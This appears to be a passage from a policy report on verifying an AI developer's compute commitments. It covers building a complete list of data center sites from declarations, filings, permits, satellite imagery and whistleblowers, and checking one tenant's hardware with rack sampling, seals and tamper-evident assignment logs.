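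A rule that covers only large sites would therefore have an obvious gap. If inspectors visited only sites where the developer has more than 10,000 chips, the developer could put 3,250 in each of ten smaller sites and have enough for a 10^26 run, or a somewhat smaller one after the losses from distance. No single site would look suspicious. Inspectors would do better to apply the limit to the developer's total across all sites and providers, adding unexplained chip-hours in Indiana to those in Texas.

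Some researchers doubt that any limit on computing can survive this trend. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile." It also cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling distributed computing everywhere. This is a strong objection to a worldwide ban but a weaker one to a single company's promise. Inspectors would know whose contracts, payments and engineers to examine, and wouldn't need to control everyone else's computers.

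### Which clusters to inspect

The draft treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets very low limits on the size of unmonitored clusters. In addition to the training thresholds in the table, it would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a prohibited run on a single unmonitored cluster would be too slow to be practical.

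Linking many such clusters would weaken that protection. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, concludes from simulations that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using clusters too small for any proposed registration rule to cover, although the cost rises steeply at the largest scales. The simulations rely on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, so the figures for frontier-scale runs are uncertain. Of the countermeasures, Rahman is most confident in chip registries, whistleblower programs, limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and ordinary intelligence and police work. Bandwidth caps and internet traffic monitoring would probably fail because a determined developer could get around them.

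Lowering the limits further would catch more of these clusters, but it would also affect more people who have nothing to do with the developer. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that reducing the permitted size of unmonitored clusters makes tracking harder and more intrusive. This would be especially true in shared buildings, because the treaty counts chips in the same place as one cluster. Its example is three eight-GPU servers in a single building. Read literally, the rule would cover a colocation building where a hospital, a bank and a university each kept one such server, and it could cover thousands of tenants across a large provider's data centers. Baker and colleagues limited their scheme to large-scale use partly to leave smaller users alone.

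When only one developer has made a promise, inspectors could count every chip that developer rents or owns, down to a single server, and look at other tenants only above a much higher limit. No published proposal appears to do this. The higher limit would still have to be low enough to make it impractical for the developer to use other customers' accounts. If inspectors ignored other tenants with fewer than 1,000 H100s, a developer would need 33 front customers just below the limit to complete a 10^26 run in 90 days, or four to complete a 10^25 run in the same time.

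## Establishing a complete list of sites

Inspectors can add up a developer's unexplained chip-hours only if they know every site where it has chips. Nobody publishes such a list, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, there is not even a complete public database of data center locations. Inspectors would have to build their own list, starting with the sites the developer tells them about and then searching for any it left out.

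Financial auditors test separately whether the items in a company's accounts are real and whether any are missing. For the first test, they pick entries from the accounts and look for the matching goods or bills. For the second, they start with records from outside the accounts, such as a supplier's bills, and check that each one appears in the accounts. Similarly, inspectors can confirm that declared sites exist by visiting them, but they will find a missing site only by starting from records kept by someone other than the developer.

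### The developer's declaration

The first document is a list that a senior executive of the developer signs. It needs a separate entry for each hall or cage, because one contract may cover several buildings. The table shows what an entry might contain, with invented examples, and who else should have a record of each fact.

| Item | Example | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Street address, building 2, hall B | The landlord and the local permit office |
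| Companies | The landlord, the provider and the subsidiary that signed for the developer | Each of those companies |
| Chips | 20,000 Nvidia B200s | The server supplier and whoever owns the chips |
| Power | 40 megawatts for computing equipment | The landlord and the electricity company |
| Dates | Lease signed in March 2026, first chips due in March 2027 | The provider and the delivery company |
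| Status | Under construction, in use, in storage or given up | The provider |

Chips in a cloud region have no fixed data hall, so their entry in the site list would give the region, the account numbers and the number of reserved chips. For chips rented by the hour, the entry would give the total chip-hours for each month.

The list should end with a signed statement that the developer, its subsidiaries and anyone acting for them have no other computing. This gives inspectors a specific claim to disprove, though it doesn't prove that the list is complete. It also makes a deliberate omission a violation in itself, even if inspectors never learn what the undeclared chips were doing. Governments make similar declarations about their nuclear material and facilities. No AI proposal appears to set out a hall-by-hall declaration for a developer that rents.

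### Matching the providers' declarations

Inspectors would next send every likely provider the names of the developer and its subsidiaries, and ask for every site where the provider supplies them with computing or space. Providers normally keep customer information confidential, so the developer would have to sign a waiver for each one. The replies should go straight to the inspectors so that the developer can't edit them, just as auditors have a bank confirm a company's balance to them directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also compares the sender's and the receiver's reports when nuclear material moves between countries.

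Cloud companies could quickly identify a developer's sites from their billing records, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as possible today. But nobody combines the records of different companies, and the records leave out hardware on the developer's own premises.

If a provider reports three sites and the developer listed two, inspectors have found either an unlisted site or a clerical error, and the developer has to explain which. If the developer lists a hall that no provider mentions, the contract is most likely in another company's name. Matching lists are good evidence about the providers that replied, but not about providers that inspectors didn't think to ask or capacity rented under a name that wasn't in the letter. Finding capacity rented under another name depends on how well providers check their customers' identities.

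### Contracts, invoices and leases

Inspectors can find providers they missed by checking the developer's bank statements. These are a better starting point than its contracts, since a dishonest developer would remove the contract that mattered. Inspectors would take every payment to a company that sells computing, floor space, electricity, network links or server maintenance, and ask which declared site it was for. Auditors use a similar method after a financial year ends, when they go through later payments to find debts that the company should have recorded in that year.

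The threshold for checking a payment has to be low. At the illustrative $3 per chip-hour used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $21 million. Spread evenly over three months and five suppliers, that is $1.4 million a month to each, a small amount for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing.

Some less obvious records are more useful than cloud contracts for locating sites. A cloud invoice may give only a region, but a network company's bill for a private fiber link usually gives the address at each end. An insurer needs to know where the equipment it covers is. Some American states and counties tax business equipment, so a developer that owns servers there has to report them to the local tax office.

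Inspectors who check the developer's bank statements would still miss computing that it does not pay for in cash. An investor might supply chips in return for shares, or a partner might train a model on its own machines and hand over the result. Inspectors would therefore also have to read investment and partnership agreements for any promise of computing.

### Securities filings

Inspectors can also search the filings of suppliers that have to publish accounts. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings between January 1 and July 17, 2026 that named Anthropic, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Most came from investment funds and would not help anyone find a data center, but a few contained a location.

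The best example is the Kentucky lease. TeraWulf (2026), the landlord, announced on July 6 that Anthropic had signed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts of computing equipment at a campus in Hawesville. The first part is due to open in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. TeraWulf also reported the lease to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on July 6. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026) adds that the campus covers 790 acres and was formerly an aluminum smelter.

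A separate record confirms the site. TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet*, which the state's governor required, describes a 482-megawatt electricity supply agreement for the same campus and names Anthropic as the tenant. The 482 megawatts include cooling and other overheads. The ratio of 482 to 401 is 1.2, which matches what Epoch AI assumes for an efficient data center at full load. The plan also puts the cost of Anthropic's servers at about $10 billion, close to the $10.4 billion that Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives for servers and networking at 401 megawatts.

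In an answer to the state's attorney general, TeraWulf put the computing capacity at about 370 megawatts, which does not fit the rest of the plan. This may be an earlier estimate, but inspectors should ask about the 31-megawatt difference because it would power about 22,000 H100s. None of these documents gives the type or number of chips.

Anthropic's agreement with CoreWeave is harder to use for listing sites. CoreWeave (2026) announced it on April 10 and said the computing capacity would start to come online later in the year. The announcement doesn't include an address, the capacity in megawatts or the number of chips. In July, Cape Fear Advisors wrote that the deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings, and that a text search of the company's 2026 filings had found no mention of Anthropic.

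The quarterly results attached to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) list the Anthropic agreement among the quarter's new business. CoreWeave submitted the form to the SEC on May 7, but it "furnished" the attachment instead of formally filing it, which carries less liability for mistakes. An inspector who relied on a text search would have missed the listing, and would do better to read the attachments. The attachment adds nothing about where the chips are, however. CoreWeave had 51 active data centers at the end of June, according to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and the chips could be in any of them or in one that CoreWeave has yet to open.

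Other companies disclose a building but not its tenant. Hut 8, a cryptocurrency miner that now develops AI data centers, disclosed a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion at a campus in Nueces County, Texas. Bloomberg Government's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Hut 8 declined to name the customer. Cape Fear Advisors found that the chip company Broadcom referred to "a customer" in its filing about a $29 billion guarantee and then named Anthropic in a press release. Inspectors should read a supplier's filings and press releases together.

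This method misses private suppliers and often the biggest providers, because a contract that would dominate a small landlord's accounts is too small to stand out in Google's. Each company also decides which contracts are important enough to disclose. In May, SEC staff asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing its agreement with Anthropic as a material contract.

### Chip sales and serial numbers

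Every site needs chips, and only a few companies design them, so inspectors could also find sites by tracing chips from the factory. A chip maker would give them the serial numbers of the chips it had shipped and the name of each buyer. Server builders would provide records of which chips went into each server and where they sent it. A chip registry would keep this information up to date as chips changed hands.

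Suppose the suppliers' records show 40,000 chips going to a leasing company that serves the developer, and inspectors find 36,000 of those serial numbers at declared sites. The other 4,000 could be in transit, in storage, under repair or at a site missing from the list. 4,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in less than 90 days.

The method works best for chips that the developer owns or leases as a block. It works less well for cloud computing, where the sales records name only the provider. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, so there may be no sale to an outside buyer, and inspectors would need the companies' production and installation records. Inspectors could also lose track of chips that are resold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that even American export controls, which depend on knowing where chips end up, include no means of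 checking who uses a chip after its sale.

### Power connections and permits

Planning a large data center creates records at the electricity company and in local government offices before the site has any chips. TeraWulf signed its electricity agreement for the Kentucky campus on March 20, 2026, more than three months before it announced the lease with Anthropic and well over a year before the first computing capacity is due. The agreement then went to the state's Public Service Commission for approval, and this created a public case file.

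Permits can be even more detailed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that data centers normally need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and that the application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. The generators' combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI data centers it is increasingly much lower, so inspectors shouldn't rely on it alone.

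These records may list unfamiliar subsidiaries. Justified DataPower LLC is the subsidiary behind the Kentucky electricity agreement, while Raylan Data LLC leased the campus to Anthropic. A loan agreement that TeraWulf (2026) reported in March involves both companies. Inspectors would need a table of such names for every provider and landlord, or they might not realize that two records describe the same building.

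Power records show that someone plans to use a lot of electricity at an address. They are much less useful for finding a tenant that moves into an existing building, because the landlord already has the connection and the permits. The 3,250 H100s needed for a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days would draw about 4.6 megawatts, which a large colocation building could supply without applying for a new connection or permits.

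### Satellite images and Epoch AI's data center list

Satellite images can reveal sites that nobody declared. Researchers at Epoch AI, which maintains the most detailed public list of AI data centers, begin with news reports, company announcements, social media and older databases. When these give only an approximate location, they search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found data centers by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites near one of Meta's in Ohio.

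An AI data center looks much like a warehouse from above, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment with large fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Free images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, but counting the fans requires much sharper ones, with each pixel covering 30 centimeters or less. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so buying them for a few hundred known sites would be a minor expense.

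The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, and then calculates:

computing power in megawatts = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. They have also made large mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. They compare several sources when they can. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, six sources gave estimates of 139 to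 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimated a site at 100 megawatts, the true figure would probably be between 71 and 140 megawatts. The extra 40 megawatts at the top would power nearly 29,000 H100s, close to the number needed for a 10^26 run in 90 days. An inspector could use such an estimate to notice a site missing from the declaration, but it is too imprecise to check the number of chips at a declared site.

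Coverage of Epoch AI's list has improved quickly. The list began with 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It now has 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It ranks the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest by power, at 1,037 megawatts.

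The missing half is unrepresentative, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, covers the United States better than other countries, and acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings are particularly difficult because they have no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. A 10^26 run over 90 days needs only about 45 megawatts, so a developer could do it at a site smaller than most on the list.

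Even a perfect set of images would not identify the tenants of a shared building, because the cooling equipment looks the same whether one company rents all the halls or ten companies rent one each. At Colossus II, Epoch AI can estimate the total power but not Anthropic's share. Epoch AI says that arrangements between AI companies and their providers are often secret, and that it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data center or what share they have.

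For shared sites, then, the images mainly help inspectors decide whom to question. Inspectors could write to the operator of each of the 96 data centers and ask whether the developer, or anyone supplying it, has space or chips there. A signed "no" from every operator would rule out roughly half the world's AI computing power, provided the operators were honest and knew who their customers' customers were. Epoch AI has not proposed using its list this way.

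### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work with the machines may know about a site that appears in no public record. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and staff interviews among their six main layers of verification, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. They consider the programs and interviews relatively simple to set up because neither requires new technology. They are less sure how well the programs would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

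Some employees would be more useful to interview than others. The staff who plan the developer's computing capacity and the engineers who connect sites to its network should know every site, and finance staff see any bills that nobody can explain. Inspectors could ask each of them separately to list the places where the company has chips, without showing them the declaration, and then compare the answers. If an employee mentions a building in Ohio that is missing from the declaration, inspectors have a specific lead, even if the employee doesn't know what happens there.

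Landlords' employees and contractors are another source of information about sites. TeraWulf expects 800 to 1,000 construction workers at the Kentucky campus and about 95 permanent employees of its own, in addition to Anthropic's staff. A site with that many workers would be hard to keep secret. But a few racks in a colocation building might need only occasional visits from two technicians, and in a cloud region the technicians may not know whose work runs on the machines they repair.

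Whistleblowers would need a confidential way to reach the inspectors, protection from dismissal and lawsuits, and perhaps a reward. In large cases, for example, the SEC pays people who report securities fraud between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such programs narrow to limit the damage to legitimate business secrets. A question such as "Does the company have chips at any site not on this list?" would be narrow enough. If nobody comes forward, inspectors learn little, because there may be nothing to report, or the people who know may be too frightened or too well paid to report it.

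### Estimating how many sites are missing

Once inspectors have two lists from different sources, they can use the overlap to estimate how many sites are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Nobody appears to have proposed the method for data centers.

Suppose the developer declares 18 sites. Inspectors, working only from permits, payments and images, have found 12 sites that they are confident it uses, and 10 of these are also in the declaration. The developer therefore declared 10 of the 12 sites that inspectors found independently, or 83%. If it declared 83% of all its sites, and those come to 18, then the total is:

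18 × 12 / 10 = 21.6

The estimated total is about 22 sites. The two lists together contain 20 different sites (18 + 12 − 10), so about two are probably missing from both. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and a standard error calculation gives a range of about 20 to 25.

The calculation assumes that a site's chance of being on one list is unrelated to its chance of being on the other. This is rarely true for data centers. A huge campus will be on both lists because it is hard to hide from satellites and pointless to leave out of a declaration, while a cage in an old colocation building may be on neither. If the developer has another eight such cages that are on neither list, the three numbers in the formula don't change, so the estimate stays at 22 when the true total is 30. In general, the estimate is too low if both lists tend to miss the same kind of site.

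A dishonest developer that knew which 12 sites inspectors had found could also manipulate the result by including all of them in its 18. The estimate would be 18 × 12 / 12, or exactly 18, and the declaration would appear to be complete. Epoch AI's list is public, so any developer can make sure its declaration includes every site on it. Inspectors should finish their own list first and keep it secret until the developer has signed its declaration.

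They can reduce the bias by making separate estimates for large campuses, rented halls and small cages, and by using sources that fail in different ways. A list drawn from payment records, for instance, is as likely to include a small site as a large one with the same cost per chip. Both lists must also define a site the same way. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they have the same owner or operator, whereas the declaration would list every hall.

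Even a good estimate of the number of missing sites doesn't show how large they are. Two missing sites could be cages with 30 chips each or halls with 30,000 each. If the estimate is five or six missing sites, inspectors should keep searching, but an estimate of zero would not prove that the list is complete.

### What nuclear inspectors do about undeclared sites

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected the reactors and nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad. After the war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that they had had no right to enter. An AI developer could similarly hide work from inspectors by declaring one of its halls in a data center and leaving another off the list.

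The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can sign on top of their basic agreement. Those that sign must describe every building on a nuclear site, including those without nuclear material, and report on the companies that make specialized equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit other places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They compare the declarations with satellite images, trade records and information from other governments.

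Applied to a developer, these rules would require each provider to give inspectors a plan of the whole building with the developer's halls marked, and to say whether each remaining space was empty, in use by someone else or under construction. Inspectors would not need the other tenants' names at this stage. A short-notice visit to confirm that a hall reported as empty was empty would not expose anyone's secrets.

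Work with uranium or plutonium leaves tiny particles that nuclear inspectors can pick up on a cotton cloth years later. Inspectors of computing clusters would find it hard to do the same, because a chip leaves no trace of the model it trained. Even in the nuclear case, outsiders have often been the first to reveal a secret site. An Iranian opposition group in exile exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it. Inspectors therefore have good reason to take whistleblowers seriously.

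### Subleases, storage, foreign sites and updates

A developer can easily leave out some sites without lying. The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* reports that some customers sublet CoreWeave chips from Microsoft. A developer that did this might list Microsoft and leave out CoreWeave. Each provider should report where it got the capacity as well as who has it now, and inspectors should trace the capacity from provider to provider until they identify the building that houses it.

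Ownership can also change without any chip moving. On the day it announced the Kentucky lease, TeraWulf said it was selling its majority share of a 168-megawatt project in Texas to a group led by Fluidstack. A list organized by owner would soon be out of date, so each site needs a permanent number tied to its map coordinates.

Sites under construction belong on the list from the day the developer signs a contract or reserves power there. The Kentucky campus would therefore be on the developer's list in 2026, even though it has no chips yet. With a later deadline, a site can go unreported while it is being built. When Iran disclosed its underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, it argued that it only had to report a new plant 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA held that Iran should have reported the plant as soon as it decided to build it.

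Chips in storage use no power and can't be seen from above, so the site list needs separate entries for them, with a warehouse address and serial numbers. Some chips will be in storage for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, so a fast-growing developer could have tens of thousands in boxes at any time. Inspectors could put numbered seals on the boxes and investigate any chips that stayed in storage much longer than three months.

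Foreign sites need the same entries, but inspectors would have fewer records to check them against. Permits may not be online, the landlord may not publish accounts, and substations in countries such as China are often inside buildings, hidden from satellites. Even a very large site may be unfamiliar to inspectors. The fifth-largest data center on Epoch AI's list, at 473 megawatts, is in the Malaysian state of Johor. An American provider's head office can report on its foreign regions. For other providers, inspectors may have to rely on only the developer's payments and staff, and they would need the host country's permission to visit.

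Countries update most of their Additional Protocol declarations once a year and report exports of specialized nuclear equipment every quarter. That would be too slow for rented chips. A 10^25 FLOP training run takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a developer that rented just over 220,000 H100s, as many GPUs as Colossus 1 has, could finish it in about 32 hours. The developer would have to notify inspectors before it started using any new block of chips, and again when it gave one up. It would also submit a full signed list every quarter, so that inspectors could repeat the cross-checks on a regular schedule, and providers would report monthly totals for anything rented by the hour.

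## Fixing the boundary of one tenant's hardware

Even with a list of sites, inspectors in a shared building have to decide which machines are the developer's. If they include too many, they will examine the equipment of companies that never agreed to an inspection. Leaving some out could let the developer train on uninspected machines a few meters away. The developer may also declare machines that aren't there. For example, it could declare 20,000 chips in a hall, keep 4,000 of them at a secret site, and report those as idle.

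No published proposal for verifying AI agreements appears to explain how to draw a boundary around one customer's hardware in a shared building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) is the closest guide. It describes how inspectors could check that exported chips are still where the buyer said they would be. The procedure below adapts its steps and adds some from nuclear inspection and ordinary data center practice.

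### What is separate and what is shared

A tenant boundary has several layers, and they don't always coincide. A company can have its own locked room and still share a cooling plant with other tenants. The table shows the usual pattern, though contracts vary.

| Layer | Leased hall | Locked cage | Reserved cloud cluster | Hourly rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Own room | Own fenced area | Whole machines, often whole racks, in a hall with other tenants | One machine or part of one, anywhere in the region |
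| Power | Own distribution and meters; shared substation and generators | Own metered circuits; shared backup power | Shared; the provider may meter each rack | Shared |
| Cooling | Own units or liquid loop; often a shared chilled-water plant | Shared room air; sometimes its own liquid loop | Shared | Shared |
| Fast network between chips | Separate | Separate | Often shared switches, divided by software | Shared switches divided by software, or no fast network |
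| Storage | Separate | Separate | Often a shared system with separate volumes | Shared system with separate volumes |
| Control plane | The tenant's, or a neocloud's | The tenant's | The provider's | The provider's |

An electricity meter helps inspectors only if it covers the same machines as the declaration. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, 20,000 declared H100s should draw roughly 28 megawatts. If the meters on the hall's power feeds read 32 megawatts, the extra 4 megawatts could be supplying about 2,900 undeclared chips, or a neighbor's equipment on the same feed. An electrician can find out which by tracing the cables from the switchgear to the racks. In a colocation building, inspectors can also compare the reading with the contract, since Morgan Lewis advises both sides to define the power allocated to the tenant's equipment.

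Cooling provides a separate check, because a machine on a hidden power feed still gives off heat. For a water loop, the heat is easy to calculate:

heat in kilowatts = liters per second × 4.2 × temperature rise in °C

The loop needs a flow of about 670 liters per second to carry away 28 megawatts with a 10-degree rise. If inspectors measure 800 at the same temperature rise, the water is absorbing nearly 34 megawatts, so something else is heating it. This check works only if the loop serves the developer alone and takes nearly all the heat. Many servers release some of their heat into the room, and measurements at a plant that chills water for the whole building give only the building's total.

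The fast network is the most important layer because it determines which chips can train a model together efficiently. In a leased hall or cage, the tenant normally has its own switches, and inspectors can see where the cables go. In a cloud cluster, the developer's machines may be plugged into the same switches as other customers' machines.

Inspectors also need to know who can read the developer's storage. A developer could save a checkpoint to a shared system, and another tenant could load it and continue the run without any cable crossing the boundary. For each storage volume, the provider would have to list the accounts that can read it.

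### The physical check

Before the visit, the developer and the provider each send inspectors a floor plan with every rack numbered, and the developer also lists the serial numbers of its hardware in each rack. Avellar and Grunewald would also ask for delivery records, and for the names and credentials of the people who will guide the visit. If the provider's plan shows 620 racks for the developer and the developer's own plan shows 600, inspectors can ask about the difference before they arrive.

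On site, inspectors first walk around the edge of the area. They look above the ceiling and below the raised floor, because a cage's fence may not extend into either space and cables can run through both. They then follow every cable that leaves the area and record where it ends and how fast the equipment at each end is. They need the speeds as well as the number of cables because one pair of optical fibers can carry anything from one gigabit per second to many thousands.

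Colocation landlords charge recurring fees for cross-connects, which are cables that link a tenant's space to another tenant or a network company, often through a shared "meet-me room." These bills make the boundary easier to check, because inspectors can compare them with the cables they find and ask for an explanation of any cable or bill without a match.

Several hundred fast fibers running into the next hall would suggest that the two halls are one tightly connected cluster. Tracing cables can rule out such a cluster, but not slower cooperation between distant sites, because a hall with only an ordinary internet connection could still take part in a DiLoCo-style training run.

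Inspectors next count the chips and check a sample's serial numbers against those declared. A chip's serial number is usually hidden inside the server, under the cooling equipment. Software can report it, but the developer may control the software. Inspectors would have to read the labels on the servers, open some servers, and obtain cryptographic proof of identity from powered-on chips where the hardware supports it.

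A criminal case in New York shows why inspectors cannot rely on labels alone. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that three men conspired to send servers containing restricted AI chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the group set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, including at an audit in August 2025. They say the group later prepared some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the three, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and will go on trial in March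 2027.

Nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem by using different checks for different kinds of deception. According to training material from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a count can reveal that an item is missing and a serial-number inventory can reveal which one, but inspectors need measurements to detect tampering or substitution. For a rack of servers, they could measure power draw. A rack with 32 H100s should draw about 45 kilowatts while running a demanding calculation, while a rack of replicas would draw almost nothing. A rack with half its chips removed would pass a count of servers but draw far less power than it should.

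### How many racks to check

A large site can have thousands of racks, so inspectors would check a random sample. If a share *p* of the racks is wrongly declared, the chance that *n* randomly chosen racks all turn out to be correct is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% probability of finding at least one wrong rack, inspectors need to sample 59 racks if 5% of the racks are wrong, and 299 if 1% are wrong.

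The formula is meant for sites with many more racks than the sample. In a hall with only 300 racks, a 1% error means three wrong racks, and the exact calculation gives a sample of 189 instead of 299. For a 5% error in the same hall, it gives 54 instead of 59.

Inspectors also have to decide how large an error to look for, and a quantity is a better starting point than a percentage. The IAEA starts from a quantity. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes the agency's criterion as the probability of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material. For AI chips, the corresponding quantity could be the 3,250 H100s that can complete a 10^25 run in 90 days.

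A site with 220,000 chips and 32 in each rack would have 6,875 racks, and 3,250 chips would fill about 102 of them, or 1.5%. Inspectors would need to check about 200 racks. If they checked only 59, they would miss all 102 about four times in ten. In a hall with 20,000 chips, the same 3,250 would be 16% of the total, and inspectors would need to check fewer than 20 racks. The number of checks depends on the share of racks that could hide a violation, so a large site needs more checks than a small one even if both have declared their chips equally carefully.

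Exact methods for calculating such sample sizes already exist. The IAEA formula is an approximation, but it overstates the exact sample size by at most three items in any case relevant to the agency's inspections. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* gives tables for American nuclear inventories of up to 15,000 items, more than twice the number of racks in this example.

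All these figures rest on assumptions that a dishonest developer would try to break:

- Inspectors choose the racks themselves, after the developer has signed its declaration, and nobody can move equipment between the choice and the check.
- Every rack has the same chance of selection. If inspectors picked a few convenient aisles, they could miss a block of wrong racks at the far end of the hall.
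- Inspectors recognize a wrong rack whenever they check one. If they recognized only 80% of them, an error of 5% would be as hard to find as one of 4%, and the sample would rise from 59 to 74.

If inspectors check 59 racks and all are correct, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all the racks are wrong. But 5% of 220,000 chips is 11,000, more than three times as many as the 10^25 run needs.

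As with the list of sites, checking what the developer declared won't reveal what it left out. Inspectors therefore need a second sample, drawn from the racks the floor plan marks as empty or assigns to other tenants. The provider would only have to prove who rents those racks, and inspectors would not need to see what runs on them.

### Seals, cameras and recounts

A count is accurate only for the day of the visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as possible today but notes that it is labor-intensive and can't be continuous. The cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose would help cover the time between visits.

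Sealing every server would not work well, because technicians have to repair them. *CoreWeave*, a review of that provider by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Meta training run on about 16,000 H100s that had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. Technicians don't have to open a server after every interruption, but inspectors who sealed every server would spend much of their time investigating broken seals. Seals would be more useful on things that people rarely touch, such as unused cable openings, floor panels along the boundary, empty racks and boxes of spare chips.

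Cameras can cover the doors and loading areas, where anyone moving a rack would have to pass. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that if someone tries to block one, the other records it. They also describe a system from nuclear inspection that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement across a virtual perimeter. A developer that replaced the video with an AI-generated copy would also have to fake the scanner data.

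Inspectors would return at short notice, draw a new sample and compare it with the first count and the repair records. Some serial numbers will have changed for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data center GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a hall with 20,000 chips would need about 90 replacements a year, so repairs would be unlikely to explain 600 changed serial numbers since the last visit.

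Between visits, inspectors could ask for individual chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing chips at random by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to an official office. In a data center, the developer could instead bring the chips to an inspector at the door, without revealing anything about the rest of the building.

### When the boundary is a software setting

In a cloud region, all of these checks could succeed and inspectors could still get the wrong answer, because the provider can reassign a machine to another tenant without physically touching it. Nanos and colleagues describe how CoreWeave does this. Each tenant gets whole machines, and every machine has a network card with its own small computer that enforces the boundary. On the fast network, each tenant has a partition key, which the hardware uses to keep tenants' machines apart. When a machine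 moves to another tenant, CoreWeave's software restarts it in a clean state and applies the new tenant's network rules.

The setting that assigns a machine to a tenant can change in seconds, although wiping and restarting the machine takes longer. If a provider assigned the developer an extra 20,000 H100s for eight hours every night, the developer could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 44 nights. Inspectors who came during the day would find every chip in its declared place.

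Inspectors therefore need a log of every machine assignment as well as a count of the machines. Each entry would give the machine's serial number, the account that received it, the start and end times, and the person or program that made the assignment. The log should also record changes to the partition keys, because two accounts whose machines can communicate over the fast network may be using them as one cluster.

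The log also needs protection against later editing. One established method adds a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. The provider would send inspectors the latest code every few minutes. The codes don't reveal the entries, so the provider could withhold other customers' names. Inspectors could later request the entries for the developer's machines and check them against the codes they already had.

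This method proves that nobody has altered the log since the provider sent the code, but not that its entries were true when written. To check that, inspectors would have to compare the log with the hardware. They could choose a rack and a time at random, ask the provider to demonstrate which account controlled the machines at that moment, and look up the matching entries. If 1% of the machine-hours in the log were false, 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

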